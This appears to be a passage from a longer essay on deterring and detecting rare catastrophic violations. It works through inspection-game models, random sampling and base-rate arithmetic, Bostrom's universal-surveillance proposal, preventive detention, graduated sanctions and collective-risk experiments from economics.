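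Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, criticised the economic theory of crime for overlooking how the police react. The chance of rain does not depend on who goes out without an umbrella, but the chance of meeting a police patrol depends on how drivers behave, because the police have less reason to patrol when nobody speeds. Tsebelis called the mistake of treating both chances as fixed the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

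### The inspection game

Suppose a laboratory would gain $300,000 from an illegal experiment but would pay a $1 million fine if caught, leaving it $700,000 worse off. An inspection costs $20,000 and always stops a violation in time. A violation that nobody stops does $1 million of expected harm, which the inspectorate counts as its own loss.

| | Inspectorate inspects | Inspectorate stays away |
|---|---|---|
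| Laboratory violates | Laboratory: −$700,000; inspectorate: −$20,000 | Laboratory: +$300,000; inspectorate: −$1 million |
| Laboratory complies | Laboratory: $0; inspectorate: −$20,000 | Laboratory: $0; inspectorate: $0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If inspectors always come, the laboratory complies. The inspections then waste money, so the inspectorate stops them, the laboratory starts breaking the rules, and the inspectors return. The only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone, is a mixed one in which the inspectorate inspects with a certain probability and the laboratory breaks the rules with a certain probability.

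Let q be the probability of an inspection. The laboratory does equally well by violating or complying when

300,000 × (1 − q) = 700,000 × q, which gives q = 30%

Let v be the probability of a violation. An inspection costs $20,000, and staying away costs v × $1 million on average, so the inspectorate does equally well either way when

20,000 = 1,000,000 × v, which gives v = 2%

Among 1,000 such laboratories, about 20 violate each year. Inspectors catch six of them and 14 continue.

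The fine does not appear in the equation for v, so if the government raises it to $3 million, 20 laboratories still violate. But the inspection rate falls to 10%, so inspectors catch only two of them, and 18 continue instead of 14. When a single violation can cause a catastrophe, the heavier fine therefore raises the risk by more than a quarter.

*Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) reaches the same result. A heavier fine reduces violations at first, but inspectors then find less and make fewer visits, so violations return to their old level. In the model, rewarding laboratories for compliance has the same effect, because it also leads inspectors to make fewer visits. Tsebelis argues that people will reach this outcome without calculating an equilibrium if they switch to whatever has been working better for them.

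The violation rate depends on how much the inspectorate loses when it misses a violation. If it suffers only embarrassment, worth perhaps $100,000, then 20% of laboratories violate the rules. If it counts an expected harm of $100 million as its own loss, only 1 in 5,000 does. Tsebelis therefore advises governments that want fewer violations to change the monitoring agency's incentives. This is difficult when catastrophes are rare, because an agency that skips inspections will almost always get away with it. Making inspections cheaper may be easier, and in this example halving their cost halves the violation rate.

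Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reached the same conclusion with two further models, one in which each side is unsure of the other's payoffs and one in which both have more than two options. But the result is disputed. *Does Punishment Matter?* revises the game using mainly British research and concludes that the severity of punishment may affect offending, though less reliably than incentives for people who obey the law.

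The evidence does not settle the matter. Tsebelis cited a 1978 review by Nagin, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. But penalties could have weak effects for other reasons, such as people giving little weight to distant years in prison. Tsebelis's result also requires that inspectors be free to inspect less often. If a law fixes the number of inspections, a heavier fine should reduce violations, as Becker predicted.

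### Announcing the inspection rate

An inspectorate can do much better by announcing a strategy in advance and binding itself to it. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call this "leadership" in *Inspection Games* (1995).

Suppose the inspectorate promises to visit 31% of laboratories each year and chooses them by public lottery. A laboratory would then lose $10,000 on average by violating, so all of them comply. The inspections cost $6,200 per laboratory, compared with $20,000 for inspections and harm together without the promise.

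von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a general version of this result, which goes back to work by Michael Maschler in 1966. It also explains why Becker and Tsebelis disagree. Becker's government chooses a detection probability and keeps to it, while Tsebelis's police adjust theirs to what the public does. With a binding commitment, a heavier fine saves money without leading to more violations. At $3 million, slightly more than 10% of laboratories need a visit, at a cost of about $2,000 each.

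The promise to inspect is hard to keep because once every laboratory complies, each $20,000 trip finds nothing, and a finance minister will ask why the trips continue. Von Stengel imagines deciding whether to send the inspector by spinning a roulette wheel whose odds can be verified. A law that required a public lottery and protected its funding would serve the same purpose.

Commitment also fails if the inspections can run out. Suppose an inspector has one visit a year, and a laboratory could violate in any month. If the laboratory is caught, it loses three times what a month's violation would earn and cannot violate again. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspector's best schedule has a 1 in 15 chance of placing the visit in each of the first 11 months. The laboratory complies until the inspector has visited, then violates every month for the rest of the year. It violates in 4.4 months on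 average, and the inspector never finds a violation.

The inspector can avoid this by deciding at random each month whether to visit, so that a visit in March doesn't rule out another in April. The chance of a visit each month would have to be just over 25%, which averages about three visits a year. An inspectorate with money for only one visit a year cannot deter every violation, however it chooses the date.

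Laboratories also have less reason to comply if inspectors may accuse them when they have done nothing wrong. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, found that announcing inspection procedures can still lead those inspected to obey the rules when false alarms are possible, under assumptions they considered reasonable.

Inspection fails most seriously against actors whom the announced inspection rate does not deter. Suppose there are ten such laboratories among the 1,000. Inspecting a random 31% of all laboratories each year catches about three of the ten and misses the other seven. If their projects take five years and inspectors draw a new random sample each year, the chance of catching any given one in time rises to 84%, but some projects may take only a few months.

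The inspection rate needed to deter people depends on what they gain by breaking the rules and the penalties they face, while the rate needed for those who can't be deterred depends on how much harm they could do. If ten of 1,000 laboratories can't be deterred and each would cause $100 million of expected harm, inspecting all 1,000 would cost $20 million and prevent $1 billion of harm, so the inspectorate should visit them all. It would still miss any laboratory it didn't know existed, as happened in Reedley.

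### What a random sample can find

Random inspections also help to estimate how many violations remain. If a share v of laboratories are violating and inspectors choose n of them at random, the earlier formula for repeated risks also gives the approximate chance of finding at least one violator:

1 − (1 − v)^n

The formula is exact if inspectors might pick the same laboratory twice. The figures below assume that they never do, which helps them slightly.

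| Violators among 1,000 laboratories | Chance that 100 inspections find at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 10 | 65% | 258 |
| 1 | 10% | 950 |

Inspecting a modest sample will show that rule-breaking is common, but finding a single violator requires inspecting almost everybody. A tax office can learn most of what it needs from a few hundred audits, because it wants to know roughly how much money it is losing. An inspectorate worried that a single violation could cause a catastrophe needs to find the one laboratory that is breaking the rules.

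Inspections can catch one violator and still miss most of the others. If ten laboratories are breaking the rules, 258 inspections have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, but find fewer than three on average. Finding one is useful as a warning that the rules are failing, but much less useful as protection unless it leads inspectors to the rest.

Samples are even less helpful when the aim is to show that violations are extremely rare. Suppose a government wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million orders for synthetic DNA break the rules. By the rule of three, it needs about three million audits with no violations. If auditors find one violation, they need about 4.7 million audits in total to support the same claim.

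Success could still leave many violations. If customers placed a billion orders a year, a violation rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 violations a year, the same number that produced a 63% risk over a century in the first example.

The figure of three million also assumes that every audit is perfect. If auditors miss half of all violations at random, they need six million audits. If all serious violators use the same trick, no number of audits is enough, because each one will fail for the same reason. An inspectorate can test for this by having its own staff place illegal orders and counting how many the auditors catch, but the staff may not think of the trick a real violator would use.

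Inspectors can find more violations by following leads than by sampling at random. If a tip or an unusual purchase narrows 1,000 laboratories to 20, they can visit all 20. But violators may learn what attracts attention and avoid it, so an inspectorate probably needs to keep some visits random. Nuclear inspectors set goals for how much missing material they should be able to detect and how soon.

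Another approach is to reduce the number of places that need watching. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Inspectors could then stay permanently at those companies' sites. They would still have to recognise dangerous orders, but would not have to search for privately owned machines.

### False alarms

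Looking for dangerous people is harder than looking for dangerous laboratories because there are so many more people. Imagine a country of 100 million people, 100 of whom are plotting mass murder. A screening system catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent people, which would be remarkably accurate. It finds 99 plotters, along with about 100,000 innocent people. The chance that someone it flags is a plotter is

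99 / (99 + 100,000) ≈ 0.1%

Although the system classifies 99.9% of the population correctly, 99.9% of the people it flags are innocent, because innocent people outnumber plotters by a million to one. Statisticians call the share of plotters in the population the base rate. When it is this low, the error rate among innocent people almost entirely determines how many people the system flags.

| Share of innocent people wrongly flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
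|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001% | 100 | 1 in 2 |

A second screen would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first's. With the same accuracy, it would leave 98 plotters and about 100 innocent people flagged. But the two screens would probably make many of the same mistakes. For example, both might flag an innocent microbiology student for reading about old epidemics.

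Human investigators could instead look into all 100,000 cases. At 40 hours each, this would occupy about 2,000 officers for a year. That seems affordable for a country trying to stop 99 mass murderers, so a screen can be useful even if it raises many false alarms. The false alarms do limit what the authorities can reasonably do next: they might check the laboratory equipment purchases of everyone flagged, but they should not arrest them all.

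A false alarm can do great harm, even when it affects only one person. In 2005, British police shot dead an innocent Brazilian man on the London Underground because they suspected him of terrorism. The officers had little time to check, and waiting would have been terrible if they had been right. A catastrophic threat puts investigators under similar pressure to act before the facts are clear.

The screen also misses one of the 100 plotters. Missing one burglar in 100 would be an excellent result, but one plotter may be enough to release a pathogen. Making the screen sensitive enough to catch that person would usually flag more innocent people too.

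Screening is much easier if only a few people have the means to cause a catastrophe. The same system, applied to 10,000 specialists, would wrongly flag about ten of them, few enough for investigators to examine each case thoroughly. As calculated earlier, a group of that size has only a 1% chance of containing a destructive person. The screening would therefore usually find no such person, but it would be cheap enough to run every year.

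### Watching everybody

If almost anyone could cause a catastrophe, screening a profession would not be enough. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" that might work in that case. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, send a drone or the police, and eventually order an arrest. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how else a government might use such a system.

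Because deterrence does not work on the apocalyptic residual, the police would have to intervene during the preparations. Whether they could depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and whether they look different from permitted work. A virologist doing something forbidden in a laboratory full of similar experiments might be harder to spot than someone assembling a bomb from unusual parts.

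Bostrom calculates that if the cost of the surveillance system fell to about $140 per person per year, watching the whole world would take less than 1% of its annual output. He thinks the system would then probably save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and the expense of dealing with them.

Spending $140 a year on each of the world's eight billion people would total about $1.1 trillion. Preventing a 1% annual risk of a $10 trillion pandemic is worth only $100 billion a year, so that risk alone would not justify the expense. But if civilisation were devastated and the world lost half its output for ten years, the damage would exceed $500 trillion, and eliminating an annual risk of about 1 in 500 would be worth $1.1 trillion a year. These sums leave out the loss of privacy, which many people would consider the most serious drawback.

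False alarms could make the system unworkable. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a month, officers would receive about 260 million false alarms a day. At 50 alarms per officer per day, that would take more than five million officers. If the software wrongly flagged each person only once every ten years, 44,000 officers would be enough. Bostrom suggests that the public could do some of the work, with 100 randomly chosen citizens watching each anonymised clip and voting on whether to investigate. At one false alarm per person per month, everyone on Earth would have to watch about three clips a day.

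The gravest objections, several of which Bostrom raises himself, concern what a government could do with the system once it worked. Despots could use it to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to hunt down people with unusual beliefs or ways of life. People who knew that every conversation was recorded might stop saying anything unpopular. The system also would not restrain the governments that ran it. Bostrom notes that states with tight control over their populations have fought the bloodiest wars, and that better surveillance might make such wars more likely.

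A government might build the surveillance system but leave most of it switched off until a threat appeared. Bostrom takes this idea seriously because a reliable network would take years to build, too long to wait once a dangerous discovery is public. He also quotes the writer Julian Sanchez on the danger, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". Officials might use compulsory home cameras scrupulously for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would still be there when someone less scrupulous took power.

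He offers two replies. The first is to design the system so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use it and each official sees only what they need. The second is that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much worse one built in a panic. This is plausible only if the careful system would satisfy people during a panic, but frightened governments have often wanted more power than they already had.

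Permanent repression is a rare catastrophe, so the formula for repeated risks applies to it too. Suppose universal surveillance ended a 1% annual risk of a pandemic but created a 0.5% annual risk of a tyranny that nobody could remove. The chance of either disaster within a century would fall from 63% to 39%. That would still be a bad exchange if the tyranny were much worse than the pandemic, and it could be, because people could rebuild after most pandemics but not under a permanent tyranny.

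Nobody knows the annual risk of such a tyranny, and history is little help because no government has ever had this technology. Anyone who accepts a small chance of a pandemic as a reason to build the system should also accept a small chance of tyranny as a reason not to build it.

### Acting on a one per cent chance

Bostrom also discusses imprisoning people before they have done anything. If a destructive technology became widely available, a government might detain anyone who, based on "unreliable indicators", had more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. He doesn't recommend this, but he thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter.

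Expected harm gives some support to preventive detention. If a successful attack would kill a million people and a suspect has a 1% chance of carrying one out, detaining the suspect prevents 10,000 expected deaths. Few people would put one person's freedom above 10,000 lives, and quarantine already confines people who may be infected but have done nothing wrong.

However, the calculation depends on the 1% being accurate. Even with the excellent screen described earlier, each person flagged has only a 0.1% chance of being a plotter, which is below Bostrom's threshold. To reach 1%, the screen would have to flag no more than about 1 in 10,000 innocent people. Unreliable indicators would do far worse, and officials who relied on them could not discover their mistake, because a detainee who never attacks anyone might have been harmless all along or might have been stopped by the detention.

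Unlike quarantine, detention also has no natural end. A patient can go home once the infection has passed, but no test can show that someone no longer wants to destroy a city.

Detaining innocent people could create new plotters. If the authorities detain 10,000 innocent people, each with 20 close friends and relatives, they give 200,000 people a grievance. If one in 2,000 of those becomes a plotter, the country gains 100 plotters, as many as it had at the start. The true proportion might be far lower, but a small one would be enough to undo the benefit of the detentions.

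Bostrom mentions a milder policy of stopping suspects from getting the necessary equipment and materials, which avoids much of this harm. Refusing someone a licence to work with smallpox is a small burden compared with prison, so it can be reasonable on much weaker evidence. The policy would not help if the weapon needed only glass, metal and a battery.

Governments have faced similar choices about other countries. According to Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the American vice president, Dick Cheney, heard that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met al-Qaeda's leaders. In November 2001 he proposed that if there was a 1% chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government should respond as if it were certain.

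The doctrine goes well beyond taking small probabilities seriously. A 1% chance of a $10 trillion loss justifies spending up to $100 billion to prevent it, but treating the loss as certain would justify spending up to $10 trillion. A government that went to war over every such threat would fight 100 wars, on average, to stop one real weapon. Each war could also cause a catastrophe.

In March 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, mainly on the grounds that it had weapons of mass destruction. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles and that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. The violence that followed the invasion killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians and nearly 4,500 American troops.

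The Iraq war is a poor test of whether governments should act on small probabilities, though it is often presented as proof that doing so is foolish. American intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, not that there was a 1% chance of this. Even a government that ignored every threat below 50% might still have invaded. A government that acts on 1% chances should also expect to find nothing 99 times out of 100, so finding nothing in one case does not refute the rule.

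Iraq is better evidence of how badly governments can misjudge a hidden threat, and of how much harm a false alarm can do. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein had kept his weapons capability ambiguous partly to deter Iran. From outside, a country that is bluffing can look the same as one that is hiding weapons, and an eccentric student can similarly look like a terrorist.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq also shows the value of checking first. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme by the time they left in March. Several more months of inspections would have cost very little compared with the war. Supporters of the invasion argued that Iraq had deceived inspectors before and that waiting might give it time to finish a weapon. Delay can be dangerous if a threat is days away, but in this case there was time for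 more inspections.

### The case against maximal deterrence

In *Minimally Sufficient Deterrence*, the criminologist Braithwaite (2018) argues against punishing every violation as harshly as possible, even for ordinary crime. A government frightened of catastrophe may be tempted to punish this harshly, but punishment can provoke defiance as well as fear, and Braithwaite thinks defiance is usually the stronger effect. Prison is expensive and can make prisoners more likely to offend again. He would still keep punishment, because most offenders would refuse to repair the harm they had done if nothing worse could happen to them.

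Braithwaite proposes a pyramid of responses. Regulators normally start at the bottom by talking to the offender, offering help and asking for repairs. If this fails, they move gradually to harsher penalties, and they move back down when the offender reforms. Severe punishment stays rare, which he thinks keeps the threat of it effective. He also wants detection to be as consistent as possible, and he suggests announcing a date after which the authorities will concentrate on a few rules that nobody may break.

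The emphasis on detection fits the inspection game. Suppose the government in that example set the fine at $400,000 instead of $1 million. It would have to inspect just over 75% of laboratories to deter those that can be deterred, which would cost about $15,000 per laboratory instead of $6,200. But each year it would also catch about three-quarters of those that can't be deterred, instead of less than a third. A lower fine can therefore go with better protection if the government pays for the extra inspections.

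The pyramid is harder to apply when one violation can cause the catastrophe, because regulators who start with a conversation may not get the chance to escalate. Braithwaite allows exceptions for such cases. The authorities may have to lock up a first offender who vows to kill his victim, and police may have to shoot someone who is about to set off a bomb. An unlicensed laboratory growing a pandemic virus is another such exception. The authorities should close it immediately rather than discuss improvements while it stays open, but they need not impose the harshest possible sentence on everyone who worked there.

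Most violations at licensed laboratories are much less serious, and the pyramid seems sensible for them. A technician who reports skipping a safety check gives inspectors information they might never have found, and a harsh punishment would teach everyone else to keep quiet.

The evidence for Braithwaite's approach comes from ordinary and corporate crime, and he calls it rather limited. Nobody has tested the approach on people who want to cause a catastrophe, and some of them would presumably ignore help as readily as threats. It has a better chance with their relatives and colleagues, who may notice a plot long before any inspector does. But they are less likely to report it if they expect the authorities to imprison 100 innocent people along with the plotter.

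## Laboratory games and the enforcement of social norms

Colleagues and neighbours can report a violator, but they can also punish the violator themselves, for example by refusing to share equipment. Economists have studied how well this works by having people play games for small sums of money. Some of the games end in a simulated catastrophe.

### Paying to punish free riders

In a public goods game, each player earns most by keeping their money, but the group earns most if everyone contributes. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave each of four players 20 tokens a round. Each token a player contributed to a common project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so it earned the group 1.6 tokens but returned only 0.4 to the contributor. If everyone contributed everything, each player ended the round with 32 tokens, but a player who kept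 all 20 while the other three contributed everything ended with 44.

When players could not respond to free riders, contributions fell over ten rounds. In other games, players could see how much each of the others had given and pay to punish them. One token bought one punishment point, which cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%, and further points cost more. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, the chance to punish raised average contributions from about 19% of the tokens to 58%. When the same four people stayed together, it raised them from about 38% to 85%.

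A selfish player in a reshuffled group would never punish, because punishing costs money and mainly improves how the target behaves towards other people. Players punished anyway, and more heavily the further someone fell below the group's standard. One punisher was rarely enough to make free riding pay less than contributing. In the example, the free rider still kept about 40 tokens if one person bought a single punishment point, but only about 31 if all three did, slightly less than the 32 from contributing.

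The people a regime regulates may therefore do some of its enforcement themselves, but this doesn't work everywhere. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods games with 16 comparable pools of participants around the world. In some pools people punished only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors just as much. According to *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment*, university students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich tended to start cooperating quickly, while many students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens paid to punish people more generous than themselves. Begley reported in *Human nature the world over* that the most cooperative participants gave 90% of their chips and the least cooperative gave 29%, and described the punishment of cooperators as revenge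 against those who had enforced the norm.

In some pools this kind of punishment was strong enough to cancel the whole benefit of letting people punish each other. It was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Sixteen pools can't show that weak institutions caused it, but the pattern is a reason not to rely on laboratories to police one another. If most laboratories break the rules, one that reports a dangerous experiment might lose its collaborators for doing so.

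### Mild penalties that rise

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for similar behaviour outside the laboratory. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. Those that lasted usually had graduated sanctions, with a small penalty for a first offence and larger ones for repeated or serious offences. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules of the common forest might demand a little cash or saké, but the village could ostracise or banish a persistent offender.

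A small first penalty makes sense when most offenders are neighbours who had a bad season or misunderstood the rule. They learn that someone is watching, and everyone else sees that rule-breakers get caught. A small penalty also avoids the defiance that Braithwaite expects from harsh punishment.

Suppose a farmer gains $50 each time he takes water out of turn. The first fine is $20, and the fine doubles with each further offence. If his neighbours always notice, he might steal two turns of water from the village, paying $20 and then $40, but he would stop there because the third fine would be $80.

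Leniency works much less well when violations are hidden. If the neighbours notice only one theft in ten, a fine of $80 costs the farmer $8 per theft on average. He keeps stealing until the next fine is above $500, which takes five detected thefts, or about 50 thefts in all. Leniency also requires that the same people keep meeting, because a visitor who steals once and leaves never faces the higher fines.

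Most importantly, graduated sanctions work only if the village survives the violations that happen before the penalties become serious. Imagine that 1,000 laboratories each commit two violations before the fine is large enough to stop them. Together, the 2,000 violations carry a risk of about 2% of starting a pandemic if each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, and 86% if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Graduated sanctions therefore have the same limit as Braithwaite's pyramid and suit minor lapses much better than secret work on a pandemic virus.

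### Games that end in a catastrophe

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people would pay to prevent a shared loss. Each of six players started with €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds towards a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group's contributions reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If they fell short, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the version they played.

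A fair share was €20, which left each player in a successful group with €20.

| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Average left for someone who gives nothing and whose group falls short | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures in the bottom row were sensible. Players who kept their money had €36 on average, so paying €20 to prevent the loss would have been a waste. Only the 90% version tests whether groups can prevent a catastrophe that is clearly worth preventing, and half the groups in it failed. Most of those groups narrowly missed the target, which *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* calls the worst possible outcome, because the players paid nearly the full amount and then probably lost the rest of their money.

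Barrett thinks these groups failed mainly because the players couldn't talk to each other. A player does best by giving €20 if everyone else does, but giving anything is pointless if everyone else gives nothing. Both outcomes are stable, and the players only have to agree on the better one, as drivers agree to use the same side of the road. Economists call this a coordination game.

Barrett adds that a treaty could hold such a group together. If one player pulled out, the other five could reduce their combined contribution from €100 to €84. The defector could then pay €36 and keep €4, or pay nothing and have €4 on average. Either is much worse than the €20 from staying in. But the threat is risky because a defector who refused to pay would probably ruin all six.

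### Known and unknown thresholds

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment with 400 students in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

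When the students knew both the threshold and the loss, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten avoided it. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, no group avoided the loss. Nine groups bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the tenth lowered its risk only to 93%. When both were uncertain, three groups lowered their risk to between 80% and 91%, and all ten crossed the threshold.

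Uncertainty about the threshold changed the students' incentives in the same way as it changed those of the ten countries in the earlier treaty example. With a known threshold of 150, if the other nine players had each bought 15 chips, the tenth could buy 15 for €6 or lose €15. With a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200, an expensive chip cost €1 and gained the group €2, but its buyer got only €0.20 of that, of which €0.15 came from a slightly lower chance of the loss and €0.05 from the ordinary payment. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting whatever the others do.

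When the threshold was known, 98% of the students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, 82% broke their pledges. The students proposed higher targets under uncertainty, averaging 166 chips, but their groups bought only 77 on average. In a questionnaire, they described their proposals as a way to get others to contribute.

In both groups that failed despite a known threshold, a single player bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. A group that aims exactly for the threshold will fall short if even one member defects. If everyone had aimed for 17 chips instead of 15, at an extra cost of €2 each, the group would have reached the threshold even if one member had bought none. The group could have afforded to tolerate one violator, but the other members would have had to pay for the extra chips in advance.

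### How much uncertainty is too much

A prisoners' dilemma does not begin as soon as there is any doubt about the threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range w chips wide, one more chip inside the range lowers the chance of the €15 loss by 1/w. Someone whose fellow players are doing their part will buy an expensive chip if

15/w + 0.05 ≥ 1, which gives w ≤ 15.8

Players should therefore cooperate if the range is 10 chips wide but not if it is 20. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 500 students.

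| Possible threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was only five chips wider on each side, no group avoided it. The theory predicted the point of collapse well, but it also predicted that players beyond that point would buy nothing, when in fact they bought many cheap chips.

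The value of 15.8 depends on the size of the loss. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the same formula would allow a range of about 158 chips, so players could cooperate even with a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200. A country facing a true catastrophe might therefore tolerate much more uncertainty than these students did. But in the games, there was always a number of chips that made the group completely safe, and Barrett explains that such a sharp upper limit gives players something to agree on. Real negotiators usually lack this limit because the probabilities in scientists' estimates of a real threshold decline gradually, so no specific cut in emissions completely removes the danger.

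Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, found that fear of a catastrophe made people contribute more even when its threshold was uncertain. Groups bought 49 chips on average when there was no threshold, 77 when there was an uncertain one and 151 when they knew where it was. With an uncertain threshold, the extra contributions would reduce gradual damage, but the total fell far short of what was needed to prevent the catastrophe.

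### Early warnings

If uncertainty is the problem, scientists might help by finding signs that a threshold is near. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people in groups of six. The game was similar to Milinski's, except that players could make proposals and pledges, and players whose group missed the threshold always lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through the game, some of these groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

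| What the players knew | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| $84 to $156 after a warning | 38% |
| $108 to $132 after a warning | 61% |

The less precise warning had no effect. The more precise one clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but the improvement from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant, partly because each version had only ten groups. Most groups that received the more precise warning also took an unnecessary risk. They could have been safe by contributing $132, or $22 each, but only two of the ten did so. Most of the others aimed for about $120, which left a 50% chance of disaster.

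A warning may also contain bad news about where the threshold is. In Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026), 750 adults played online in groups of five, with 40 tokens each. Some groups initially expected a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, they learned that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

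Both warnings led players to contribute more, and nearly all of the warned groups passed 100 tokens, the middle of the original range. But only 28% of groups reached 150 tokens after the less precise warning and 36% after the more precise one. The rate was also 28% among groups that had expected a threshold between 100 and 200 from the beginning, so the warnings brought no reliable improvement. Limited time was part of the difficulty, since a group that had contributed 60 tokens in the first half needed another 90 in the second, when the rules allowed at most 100.

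Even groups that knew the threshold sometimes failed to reach it when prevention was expensive. All 25 groups with a known threshold of 100 tokens reached it, but only 64% of those with a known threshold of 150 did. A player who gave a fair share of the 150 tokens kept 10, not much more than the 4 left to someone who gave nothing and suffered the loss. Every player still did better if the group succeeded, but had less to gain by trusting the others.

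A precise warning can therefore restore some cooperation, but not reliably, and it is hard to say how precise the warning must be. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty must fall to somewhere between 30% and 10% of the threshold's value, where 10% in their first experiment meant $12 on either side of $120. But in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a range of 10 chips on either side of 150, or about 7%, was already too wide. The required precision depends on the costs and losses, so no percentage from these games transfers directly to the climate. Scientists may also be able to locate a threshold precisely only when the world has almost reached it, leaving little time to respond.

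### When the lowest effort decides

In weakest-link games, contributions do not add up at all, and the least careful player sets the result for everyone. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) asked players to choose an effort from 1 to 7 in each round. In dollars, each player earned

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

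Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while another chose 1 earned only $0.10.

Nobody in this game gains by letting the others down. In groups of 14 to 16, about a third of the players chose an effort of 7 in the first round, and hardly any chose 1. But within a few rounds the lowest effort in every large group was 1, and by the tenth round most players chose 1. By contrast, most pairs who played together repeatedly reached 7.

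The difference comes from how much each player has to trust the others. Choosing 7 rather than 1 is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else will also choose 7. In a pair, a player needs to be only 50% sure of one person. In a group of 15, a player needs to be about 95% sure of each of the other 14, because 0.95^14 is roughly 0.5. The finding that people rarely free ride under the weakest-link rule may therefore not hold for large groups, where people reduce their effort because they expect someone else to do so.

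Publishing inspection results might do as much to prevent that kind of failure as punishing violators, so heavier fines may not be the best remedy. A laboratory director may be glad to follow expensive safety rules if every rival does, but needs evidence that the rivals are complying. Real laboratories have a better reason to be careful than these players did, because one laboratory's precautions lower the total risk even when another's are poor.

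### From students to states

The most obvious weakness of these experiments is that a student loses only €15, which is far less than what is at stake in a real catastrophe. Higher stakes might make governments more careful than students. However, ministers might be less careful because they are spending other people's money and may have left office before the disaster happens. The games don't show which effect is stronger.

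Short games also leave out the effect of delay. In one experiment described in the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*, groups earned a reward if they reached a target of €120. Seven of ten groups succeeded when they would receive the reward the next day, and four of ten when they had to wait seven weeks. When the reward was planting oak trees, which would mostly benefit future generations, none of the 11 groups succeeded, and they contributed €57 on average. If people behave the same way towards harms decades away, most of the catastrophe games make cooperation look easier than it would be.

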